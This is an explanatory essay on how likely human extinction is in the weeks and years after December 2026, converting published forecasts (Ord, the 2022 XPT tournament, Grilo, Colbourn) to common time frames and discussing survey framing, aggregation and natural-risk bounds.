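# How certain should we be that humanity survives to 2027? Estimating the chance of extinction in the very near term

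## What does the forecast claim, and what counts as near-certain?

Human extinction, the death of every human being, will happen eventually. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe would end humanity even if nothing else did first. The most optimistic estimate in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* is that humans have perhaps another billion years before the swelling sun ruins the Earth. A forecast of extinction therefore has little content without a date.

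Well-known estimates of extinction risk often cover about a century. Some forecasters, and a few people who bet on the question, consider periods of only years or weeks, chiefly because some of them expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become capable of killing everyone that soon. Published estimates for such short periods range from less than one in a million to tens of percent. Most of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI. But people also forecast different events over different periods, and they call survival "near-certain" or something similar, which could describe almost any small risk of extinction. Definitions and a little arithmetic clear up the confusion this causes.

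### What would have to happen

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, lists one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the death of a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used a stricter version of the second, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts).

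The choice of standard makes a large difference. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, puts the possible death toll of Covid at more than 25 million. That meets the ten-million standard for a global catastrophe but, at about 0.3% of humanity, falls far short of the tournament's. The tournament's time limit also excludes slower disasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify.

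A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could count as a global catastrophe without causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die as smoke in the upper atmosphere dimmed the sun and crops failed worldwide. (Another team expects much less soot and milder effects.) Scientific American gives about two years for a famine on that scale, which is within the five-year limit. Some 3 billion people would still be alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But anything that killed everyone between December 2026 and 2030 would also have killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so for these deadlines a forecaster should never give extinction a higher chance than global catastrophe.

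Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The blogger MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that this includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, leaving most future people with very poor lives. The takeover need not kill anyone, so it could be an existential catastrophe without being an extinction or even a global catastrophe. She also describes extinction without existential catastrophe. If enhanced descendants or AI systems with our intelligence and capacity for feeling replaced *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view.

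Existential catastrophe is also hard to forecast for a fixed date. Greaves remarks that an observer living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it was permanent, and so, on some definitions, could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Extinction is easier to verify, but its definition also varies slightly. The XPT's organisers counted any fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet on the world's survival, and under the terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on its surface. If four thousand people survived on remote islands, humanity would be extinct under the XPT's definition, but Caplan would win his bet.

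People often confuse these events, especially when they cite Ord's best-known estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. A 2023 article reports this correctly in its text, but its headline refers to extinction instead: *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* The introduction to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), gives the figure as humanity's chance "of being extinguished". Even Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the XPT, described the event in its 10% question as one of two types of "existential catastrophe" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. By Ord's definition, that event would be an existential catastrophe only if the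 survivors never recovered.

### From a century to four weeks

The deadline for the forecast that humanity would survive to 2027 was 1 January 2027, four weeks after 4 December 2026. A second deadline, the end of 2027, comes from a bet that Vasco Grilo, a sceptic about extinction risk, made in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI (described in Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Caplan's bets with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, from 2017, and with Colbourn, from 2026, both end on 1 January 2030. The XPT also asked about 2030, but "by 2030" can mean by the first or the last day of that year, and the extra year makes a three-year period about a third longer.

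A forecaster who wants to compare numbers with different deadlines needs the hazard rate, written *h*: the chance of extinction per unit of time, given survival up to then. Suppose *h* stays constant, and cut a period of length *t* into *n* short pieces. The chance of getting through one piece is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *ht*/*n*) raised to the power *n*. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

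S(t) = exp(−ht),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time *t*. The chance of extinction by then is 1 − S(t).

The same formula works for Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe, one in six over a century. That means S(100) = 5/6, so *h* = −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.0018 (0.18%) a year. Four weeks are 0.077 of a year, so *ht* is about 0.00014, which is roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of existential catastrophe in that time. The chance of extinction alone would be lower, since Ord's total also covers collapse and dystopia. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an analysis of the XPT's answers, does an equivalent calculation, taking the 78th root of the probability of surviving from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 to get the probability of surviving each year.

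Dividing a risk evenly across shorter periods is an acceptable shortcut when the risk is small. A one-in-six risk over a century comes to about 1 in 7,800 per four-week period. For large risks, division gives too low a yearly figure, because each year's risk applies only if people survived the earlier years. A 50% risk over five years divides into 10% a year, but the constant yearly risk that produces it is about 13%.

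A probability can be converted to a four-week figure only if it comes with a period. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, puts the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. At a constant rate, that is roughly between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 1,800 over four weeks. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that the future will go "really, really badly". Nobody can convert that figure without knowing what period it covers and whether "badly" means that everyone is dead.

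The constant rate is an assumption that Ord does not share. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at the present level of danger, and that the risk will either rise until we fail or fall because we "get our act together". His figure for AI, which makes up more than half of his total, also suggests that the risk is not spread evenly over the century. He based it on a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. On that reasoning, the hazard from such a system is zero before anyone builds one and may jump soon afterwards. When the rate changes over time, the sum of the hazard over the whole period replaces *ht* in the formula, and the same one in six can be consistent with very different levels of risk over the next few weeks.

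The table starts from 4 December 2026 and spreads a one-in-six risk over time in different ways. In the rising case, the rate rises linearly from zero in March 2020, when Ord's book came out, to its peak a century later.

| How the one in six is spread | By 1 January 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate over a century | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 180 |
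| Rate rising steadily from zero in 2020 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Constant rate, all within ten years of December 2026 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 18 |

If all the risk lay after 2050, every entry would be zero. So a person can accept Ord's estimate for the century and still be almost certain that humanity will survive to 2027. A near-term forecaster also has to estimate when the danger will arrive.

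### How certain is near-certain?

Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August 2026 that the chance of an AI doomsday is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. "Not zero" is consistent with a chance of one in two or one in a billion. "Near-certain to survive" is also vague, since most people would apply it to survival probabilities of 99%, 99.99% and 99.999999%.

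Multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people alive is a simple way to compare these levels of certainty. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. At 99% certainty of survival, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. At 99.99% it is 820,000, and at 99.999999% it is 82. These figures are averages over many imagined repetitions, in each of which extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen. They leave out people not yet born, whose loss is central to Ord's case for taking these risks seriously. Even so, they show how wide a range "near-certain" can cover. Ord's rate, held constant, gives a 99.986% chance of getting through four weeks without existential catastrophe. If every such catastrophe were an extinction, that would still mean more than a million expected deaths.

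*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that 5 of 157 XPT forecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and excluded those answers as nonsensical. Excluding them makes sense because evidence changes a probability by multiplying its odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. No evidence could change the mind of a forecaster who was certain in this way.

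Small probabilities are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each extra nine in a survival probability lowers the chance of extinction by one order of magnitude, so 99% leaves a 1 in 100 chance and 99.9% leaves 1 in 1,000. Ord asked readers to take his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which is about half an order of magnitude either way. Applied to his total at a constant rate, that margin gives a four-week figure between about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 1,900. MichaelA found even this surprisingly precise, which seems right because nobody has a record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI comparable to astronomers' counts of asteroids.

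The gap between two forecasts can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two measures can rank gaps differently. Moving from a 99% to a 99.99% chance of survival adds almost a full percentage point and makes extinction a hundred times less likely. Moving from 99.99% to 99.999999% adds only about a hundredth of a point but makes extinction ten thousand times less likely. The XPT's forecasts for 2100 show the same pattern. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gives catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gives them 9% and 1%. The two groups are therefore further apart on catastrophe in percentage points, but further apart on extinction as a ratio.

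Both measures are useful. Differences in percentage points correspond to differences in expected deaths, so they help a government decide how much a reduction in risk is worth. Ratios show how much evidence it would take to move from one estimate to another. Raising someone's estimate from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand takes observations about ten thousand times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not. For very short deadlines, many forecasters give estimates well below 1%, which look close together on a chart in percentage points, so the chart hides most of their disagreement.

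In 2024 Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction over the following ten years was about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn gave humanity a roughly even chance of surviving the next five years. Participants in the XPT also disagreed, with specialists more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

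## What have forecasters said about extinction within a few years?

The XPT asked forecasters for the chance of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. People usually quote the answers for 2100, but the answers for 2030 are much lower and more relevant to whether humanity will survive the next few weeks or years.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Other posts by the Forecasting Research Institute swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so only Morris's count can be right. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and others worked on nuclear weapons or existential risk in general.

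In the first of four stages, each participant made forecasts privately. They then worked in teams, exchanging arguments, revising their numbers and writing up the case for high and low estimates. Karger told 80,000 Hours that teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and that the winners received cash prizes. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so participants can have given extinction by 2030 only a small share of their attention.

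The experts may not be typical of their professions. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Both facts could mean that the remaining experts were more worried than their colleagues at large, but we can't tell from them by how much.

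Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the following median answers.

| Cause of extinction | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
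| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The experts' median for extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100, so much of the disagreement about 2030 seems to be about timing. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the superforecasters' medians imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 from 2031 to 2050, and 1 in 14,000 from 2051 to 2100. The experts' medians imply about 1 in 41,000, 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 2,600 a year for the same periods. The superforecasters therefore put most of the danger in the second half of the century, while the experts expected the yearly risk to be highest between 2031 and 2050. This is a rough reading, because the median answers for different dates may come from different people.

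The superforecasters also ranked the causes of extinction differently for 2030 than for 2100. They thought AI was one-tenth as likely as nuclear weapons and one-quarter as likely as natural causes to cause extinction by 2030, but five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2100.

The first three superforecaster figures for 2030 add up to 0.0015%, less than a sixth of the 0.01% the same group gave for extinction from any cause. Engineered pandemics could explain part of the gap. The main tournament had no question about them because some of the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. But in a survey after the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was only 0.01%, so a forecast for 2030 would presumably have been much lower.

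Some of the gap may arise because medians don't add up the way probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters each see a 0.01% risk of extinction from a different danger (AI, nuclear war or asteroids) and consider the other two negligible. The median for each danger is then close to zero, but the median total is 0.01%. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 is either 1 in 10,000 or about 1 in 67,000, depending on which medians a reader trusts.

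The superforecasters considered a global catastrophe by 2030 far more likely than extinction, with a median estimate of 0.85%. Dividing their extinction median by this figure suggests that they gave such a catastrophe about a 1 in 85 chance of ending in extinction. The same calculation for 2100 gives 1 in 9, so they expected later catastrophes to be more lethal as well as more likely.

Prize money may have slightly lowered the 2030 forecasts. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what others will say. If it scores the 2030 forecasts by what happens, forecasters who care only about the prize do best to answer zero, because zero gets the best score if humanity survives and no prizes will be paid if it doesn't. There is no sign that many participants reasoned this way, and the AI experts' median for 2030 was well above zero.

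The gap between AI experts and superforecasters also narrows among the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of AI experts on that measure, just five people, gave a median chance of 0.0003% that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, only three times the superforecasters' figure.

### What has changed since October 2022

All of these forecasts are from 2022, and participants could revise them until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters expected AI to develop slowly. Their median forecast was a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world just as profoundly, and the superforecasters gave it a 13% chance of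 arriving by 2070.

Their forecasts of extinction depended partly on when AGI would arrive. Hadshar reports that in the later survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption.

Forecasts with a shorter deadline should depend more on when AGI arrives. If AI can cause extinction by 2030 only once AGI has arrived, the superforecasters' medians of 1% for AGI and 0.0001% for extinction imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction by 2030 if AGI arrives by then. Someone who accepts that figure but now gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance should put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 1 in 20,000, fifty times the 2022 median. This calculation combines medians from two separate questions, and Bostrom affirming that AGI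 exists is an odd stand-in for a system capable of killing everyone. But it shows that a forecaster could become much more worried about extinction by 2030 without changing their mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

The superforecasters underestimated some of the growth in AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. One rough estimate of the training cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is $60 million. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

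Forecasts from outside the tournament tend to be higher than the superforecasters', although most cover the whole century. Hadshar's write-up lists a 1.9% chance of AI extinction by 2100 from Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts and build a track record. That falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, based on thirteen contributors and assuming that no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. A takeover could leave most people alive, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's, but the gap is too large to be easily explained by the difference in definition.

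One reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus both did well in a 2023 forecasting contest, and that both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a small and possibly biased sample. Even so, it makes it harder to argue that forecasting skill alone leads people to the XPT superforecasters' low numbers.

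### The same forecasts over four weeks

The estimates have different deadlines, so the last column of the table converts each to a chance of extinction in the four weeks before 1 January 2027, assuming a constant hazard rate. Such small chances are usually written as "1 in X", but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing figures with different values of X, because some readers take the bigger number for the bigger risk. The column therefore gives the chances out of a billion.

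| Forecaster | Original estimate | Over four weeks | Chances in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo (2024) | Extinction: 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 130 million | 8 |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI: 0.0001% by the end of 2030 | 1 in 107 million | 9 |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from any cause: 0.01% by the end of 2030 | 1 in 1.1 million | 940 |
| XPT AI experts (2022) | Extinction from AI: 0.02% by the end of 2030 | 1 in 530,000 | 1,900 |
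| Metaculus, as listed by Hadshar | Extinction from AI: 1.9% by 2100 | 1 in 53,000 | 19,000 |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe: 1 in 6 over a century | 1 in 7,000 | 140,000 |
| Colbourn (2024) | Extinction: 50% over five years | 1 in 95 | 11 million |

Colbourn's figure is about 1.4 million times Grilo's. But none of these people gave a probability for these four weeks, and some might reject the number in the table.

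The superforecasters' answers show how misleading it can be to assume a constant rate. Their 1% for extinction by 2100 converts to about 1 in 100,000 over four weeks, ten times the risk that follows from their answer for 2030. For AI alone, the 2100 answer gives 1 in 270,000 and the 2030 answer 1 in 107 million, a 400-fold difference. The answers are consistent because the superforecasters expected the danger to grow. For the same reason, compared with the figures that have a 2030 deadline, those from Metaculus and Ord probably overstate the risk those forecasters would give for December 2026.

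The rate can also change within a few years. Suppose someone gives humanity an even chance of surviving five years because they expect a lethal AI system to appear after three. Their estimate of the risk is zero for the first three years and, if the rate is constant after that, about 1 in 38 for every four weeks of the last two. A constant rate over all five years would make it about 1 in 95 for every four weeks.

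These estimates have also aged. The XPT's forecasts began in 2022, and by December 2026 humanity had survived half of the period up to the end of 2030. If a superforecaster spread their 0.01% evenly over that period, half of the risk has passed and the rate for the remaining years is unchanged. If they put all of it in the second half, the rate for the remaining years is twice what the table assumes. The conversion also leaves out anything forecasters have learned about AI since they made their estimates.

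### How the form of the question changes the answer

Karger told 80,000 Hours that a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. When the journalist asked whether she meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. That is five times the median forecast for 2100 among the XPT's AI experts.

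The institute found a much larger effect in a survey of the public. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, close to what the experts and superforecasters had said. The researchers then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to answer again by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

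The median probability given for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

The examples may not have corrected an initial exaggeration, because the public's second median, 1 in 15 million, is also hard to defend as a considered estimate. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is some 650 times higher. The public's second median is also suspiciously close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. Perhaps most respondents believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and expressed that with whatever number the survey offered them.

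The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about this. One blamed the scale, and argued that people mostly see percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. On this view, 0.1% sounds like a small risk and 1 in 1,000 sounds like a large one, although they are equal. Another reader expected the very rare examples to have the larger effect, and proposed a test with two groups. One would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as the 0.0003% chance of death by lightning, and the other would answer in "1-in-X" form after seeing common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

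Two pieces of evidence suggest that the examples lowered people's estimates. Karger said that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list in further work, several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. The percentage scale also hadn't prevented small answers in the original survey, where the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%. Still, 1 in 15 million is easier to enter by adding zeros to X than by typing 0.0000067%, so both changes probably contributed.

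Surveys with verbal answer options avoid this difficulty but create others. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 34% of respondents called extinction within a hundred years "somewhat" or "very" likely, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 5%, let alone 1 in 15 million. In a survey that year by the research group Rethink Priorities, 66% said that extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely". This was the lowest option available, so respondents who chose it could have meant anything from 1% to one in a billion.

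Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the new form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to change their answers less than it had changed the public's, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter, because the public's answers had moved so far. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, their 1% for extinction by 2100 would become 1 in 100,000. If it lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, their 6% would become about 1 in 170,000, and the experts would be the more optimistic group.

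The examples the experts were shown may have influenced them too. The organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' first median for AI extinction by 2100 was 6%, before discussion brought it down to 3%. This isn't strong evidence, since many of the experts came from the same community as the people who made the earlier estimates and may have held similar views for other reasons. The answers for 2030 seem less likely to have been anchored to 5%, because both groups gave far lower figures.

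The 2030 answers could still be imprecise. Morris describes research showing that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Forecasters in a tournament about extinction spend weeks thinking about it, so the second tendency applies to them. One commenter on Morris's post suspected that people write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they have so little experience with events that rare. If so, even the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030 could be too high.

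Extinction may also be harder to picture than forecasters realise. In another comment on the post, Grilo pointed out that a fall to 5,000 people, the XPT's threshold for extinction, means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. He guessed that many participants had imagined losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors from a population of 8 billion. He suggested asking about a series of intermediate losses and breaking the extinction question into steps, and he expected this to lower the estimates. He is not neutral, since his own forecast is very low, but his prediction would be easy to test.

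Researchers can check how well people judge small probabilities by asking about events with known frequencies. Karger's examples were deaths from lightning, bee stings and falling fridges. He described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, which compares different ways of asking such questions. Some ways seemed to produce more accurate answers in forecasts from a few hundred people, but he didn't yet know whether that would hold up. Morris lists two further tests, which check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. Even if a method works for events with known frequencies, it might not work for an event that has never happened.

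### One number from many forecasters

Answers also vary widely within each group of XPT participants. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' probabilities of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from exactly zero to 21.9%. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Any single figure for a group therefore depends heavily on how one combines its members' answers.

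A single answer of 21.9% among 88 forecasters brings the mean to at least about 0.25%, even if everyone else says zero. That is about 2,500 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that superforecasters gave AI an average chance of at least about 1 in 400 of killing everyone by 2030, or that the typical superforecaster put the chance at one in a million.

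The geometric mean works with ratios. It multiplies the *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, which amounts to averaging the orders of magnitude. This stops one high answer from dominating, but a single zero makes the whole product zero. Five invented forecasts show the difference:

- 1 in a billion
- 1 in 10 million
- 1 in a million
- 1 in 10,000
- 1 in 5

The mean of these forecasts is about 4%, the median is 1 in a million, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 220,000. If the first forecaster changed their answer to zero, the mean and median would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop to zero.

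An analyst can leave out the zeros or replace them with some tiny number, but the choice of number matters a great deal when there are few forecasters. With five forecasters, replacing the zero with one in a quadrillion gives a geometric mean of about 1 in 3.5 million. With 88 forecasters, replacing one zero with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a billion lowers the geometric mean by only about 15%.

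The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median, or middle, forecast, which a zero or a 21.9% can't change much. This is useful because some people in the tournament made careless mistakes. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But the median also doesn't reflect how high the estimates of a worried minority are. If 40 of the 88 superforecasters had put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 20% and the other 48 at one in a million, the median would still have been one in a million.

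There is a good argument for the mean in a case like that. If we don't know which forecaster is right and each of the 88 deserves equal trust, the overall probability is the mean of their probabilities, and the high answers rightly dominate it. The weak point is the assumption of equal trust. With the real data, it gives the person who said 21.9% a 1 in 88 chance of having the right number, and almost all of the 0.25% comes from that answer. If we gave that answer only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, it would contribute about 0.002%, which is still more than twenty times the median.

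The median can also look more certain than it is. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, Grilo noted how narrow the 95% confidence intervals were for total extinction risk by 2100. For the superforecasters, the upper end was only twice the lower end. Another reader explained that these intervals describe what the median member of such a group would say. They leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty, and they can be narrow even when the group's highest and lowest answers are many orders of magnitude apart.

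## How low a probability does humanity's survival record justify?

Forecasters who consider human extinction very unlikely often start from the fact that it has never happened. If something wiped out species like ours every few thousand years, we probably wouldn't be here. This is good evidence that some dangers are unlikely to cause extinction but poor evidence about others, and the probability it supports depends heavily on which years a forecaster counts.

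### Two hundred thousand years of natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant hazard rate of μ per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). They set *t* at 200,000 because fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old.

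Some values of μ fit that history much better than others. If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. If the annual risk were 1 in 1 million, the chance of surviving that long would be 82%.

We can set an upper bound on the extinction rate μ by rejecting any rate that would have made humanity's survival too unlikely. Suppose we reject rates that give humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 gives μ = 2.303/200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. If we reject only rates that give less than a 1 in a million chance, the bound is 13.8/200,000, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is likely to be below the lower of these bounds and almost guaranteed to be below the higher one.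 Over four weeks, the bounds give extinction probabilities of about 1 in 1.1 million and 1 in 190,000.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. Starting the record earlier, at the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, lowers the bound of 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

The lifespans of other species give an estimate of the risk rather than an upper limit. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a risk of about one in a million a year. Among the fossil studies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reviewed, the highest rate is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years and the lowest is less than a quarter of that. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate for vertebrates of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or two in a million a year. Humans may be safer than a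 typical mammal because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But our closest relatives died out somewhat sooner than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from natural causes by 2030 works out to about 1 in 2 million a year, which is close to the mammal rate. Grilo also started from one in a million a year when he explained his forecast to Colbourn. He then divided that by ten, arguing that humans keep tight control of AI development.

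### Could our survival be misleading?

Anyone who studies their own species' history belongs to a species that has survived, however dangerous its past was. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from cases in which someone is around to collect it.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people underestimate natural risks because they can only observe histories that humanity survived. In their simplest example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening during a million years of human evolution, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 100 such planets, we would expect 50 to have no eruption and five to have one that humanity survives. Observers therefore exist on 55 planets, and only five of those, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Taking 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate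 it by a factor of 5.5.

Probability estimates based on the historical record are less accurate for deadlier events. If a type of eruption always killed everyone, no observer would find one in the geological record, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no one could observe. This shadow matters most for hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, where much of the evidence comes from traces on Earth.

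Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out our own existence, which is some evidence that eruptions are rare. In the example, 55 of the 100 dangerous planets still have observers after a million years, but all 100 would if eruptions never happened. This evidence gets stronger with time. After ten such periods, fewer than 1 in 300 of the dangerous planets would still have observers. According to Thomas, this cancels the bias when the record is long, so the frequency we observe is a good guide to the true one.

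Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence was never in danger. She learns that life on Earth has gone through many generations without a fatal eruption. She should obviously conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that someone on Earth with the same information should conclude the same. A defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why it matters that the person on Earth would not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption.

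How low a probability our survival record justifies depends on how we came to have that evidence. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because they were certain to be old. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the diet would look very good. According to the anthropic shadow argument, humanity is like the centenarians. Thomas thinks we are more like the young people, because nothing guaranteed that Earth would still have inhabitants today.

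The dispute makes little difference to the bounds on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how the bounds would change if a species had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before it could study its own past. When that step came at random, the correction raised their 1 in 87,000 bound by less than a factor of two and their 1 in 14,000 bound by only about a fifth. The correction is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a shorter history than ours.

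The bounds fail only if science could hardly have appeared earlier than it did. Any species that developed science would then have already survived for about 200,000 years, so our own survival for that long would be almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a late start for science implausible as a requirement, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

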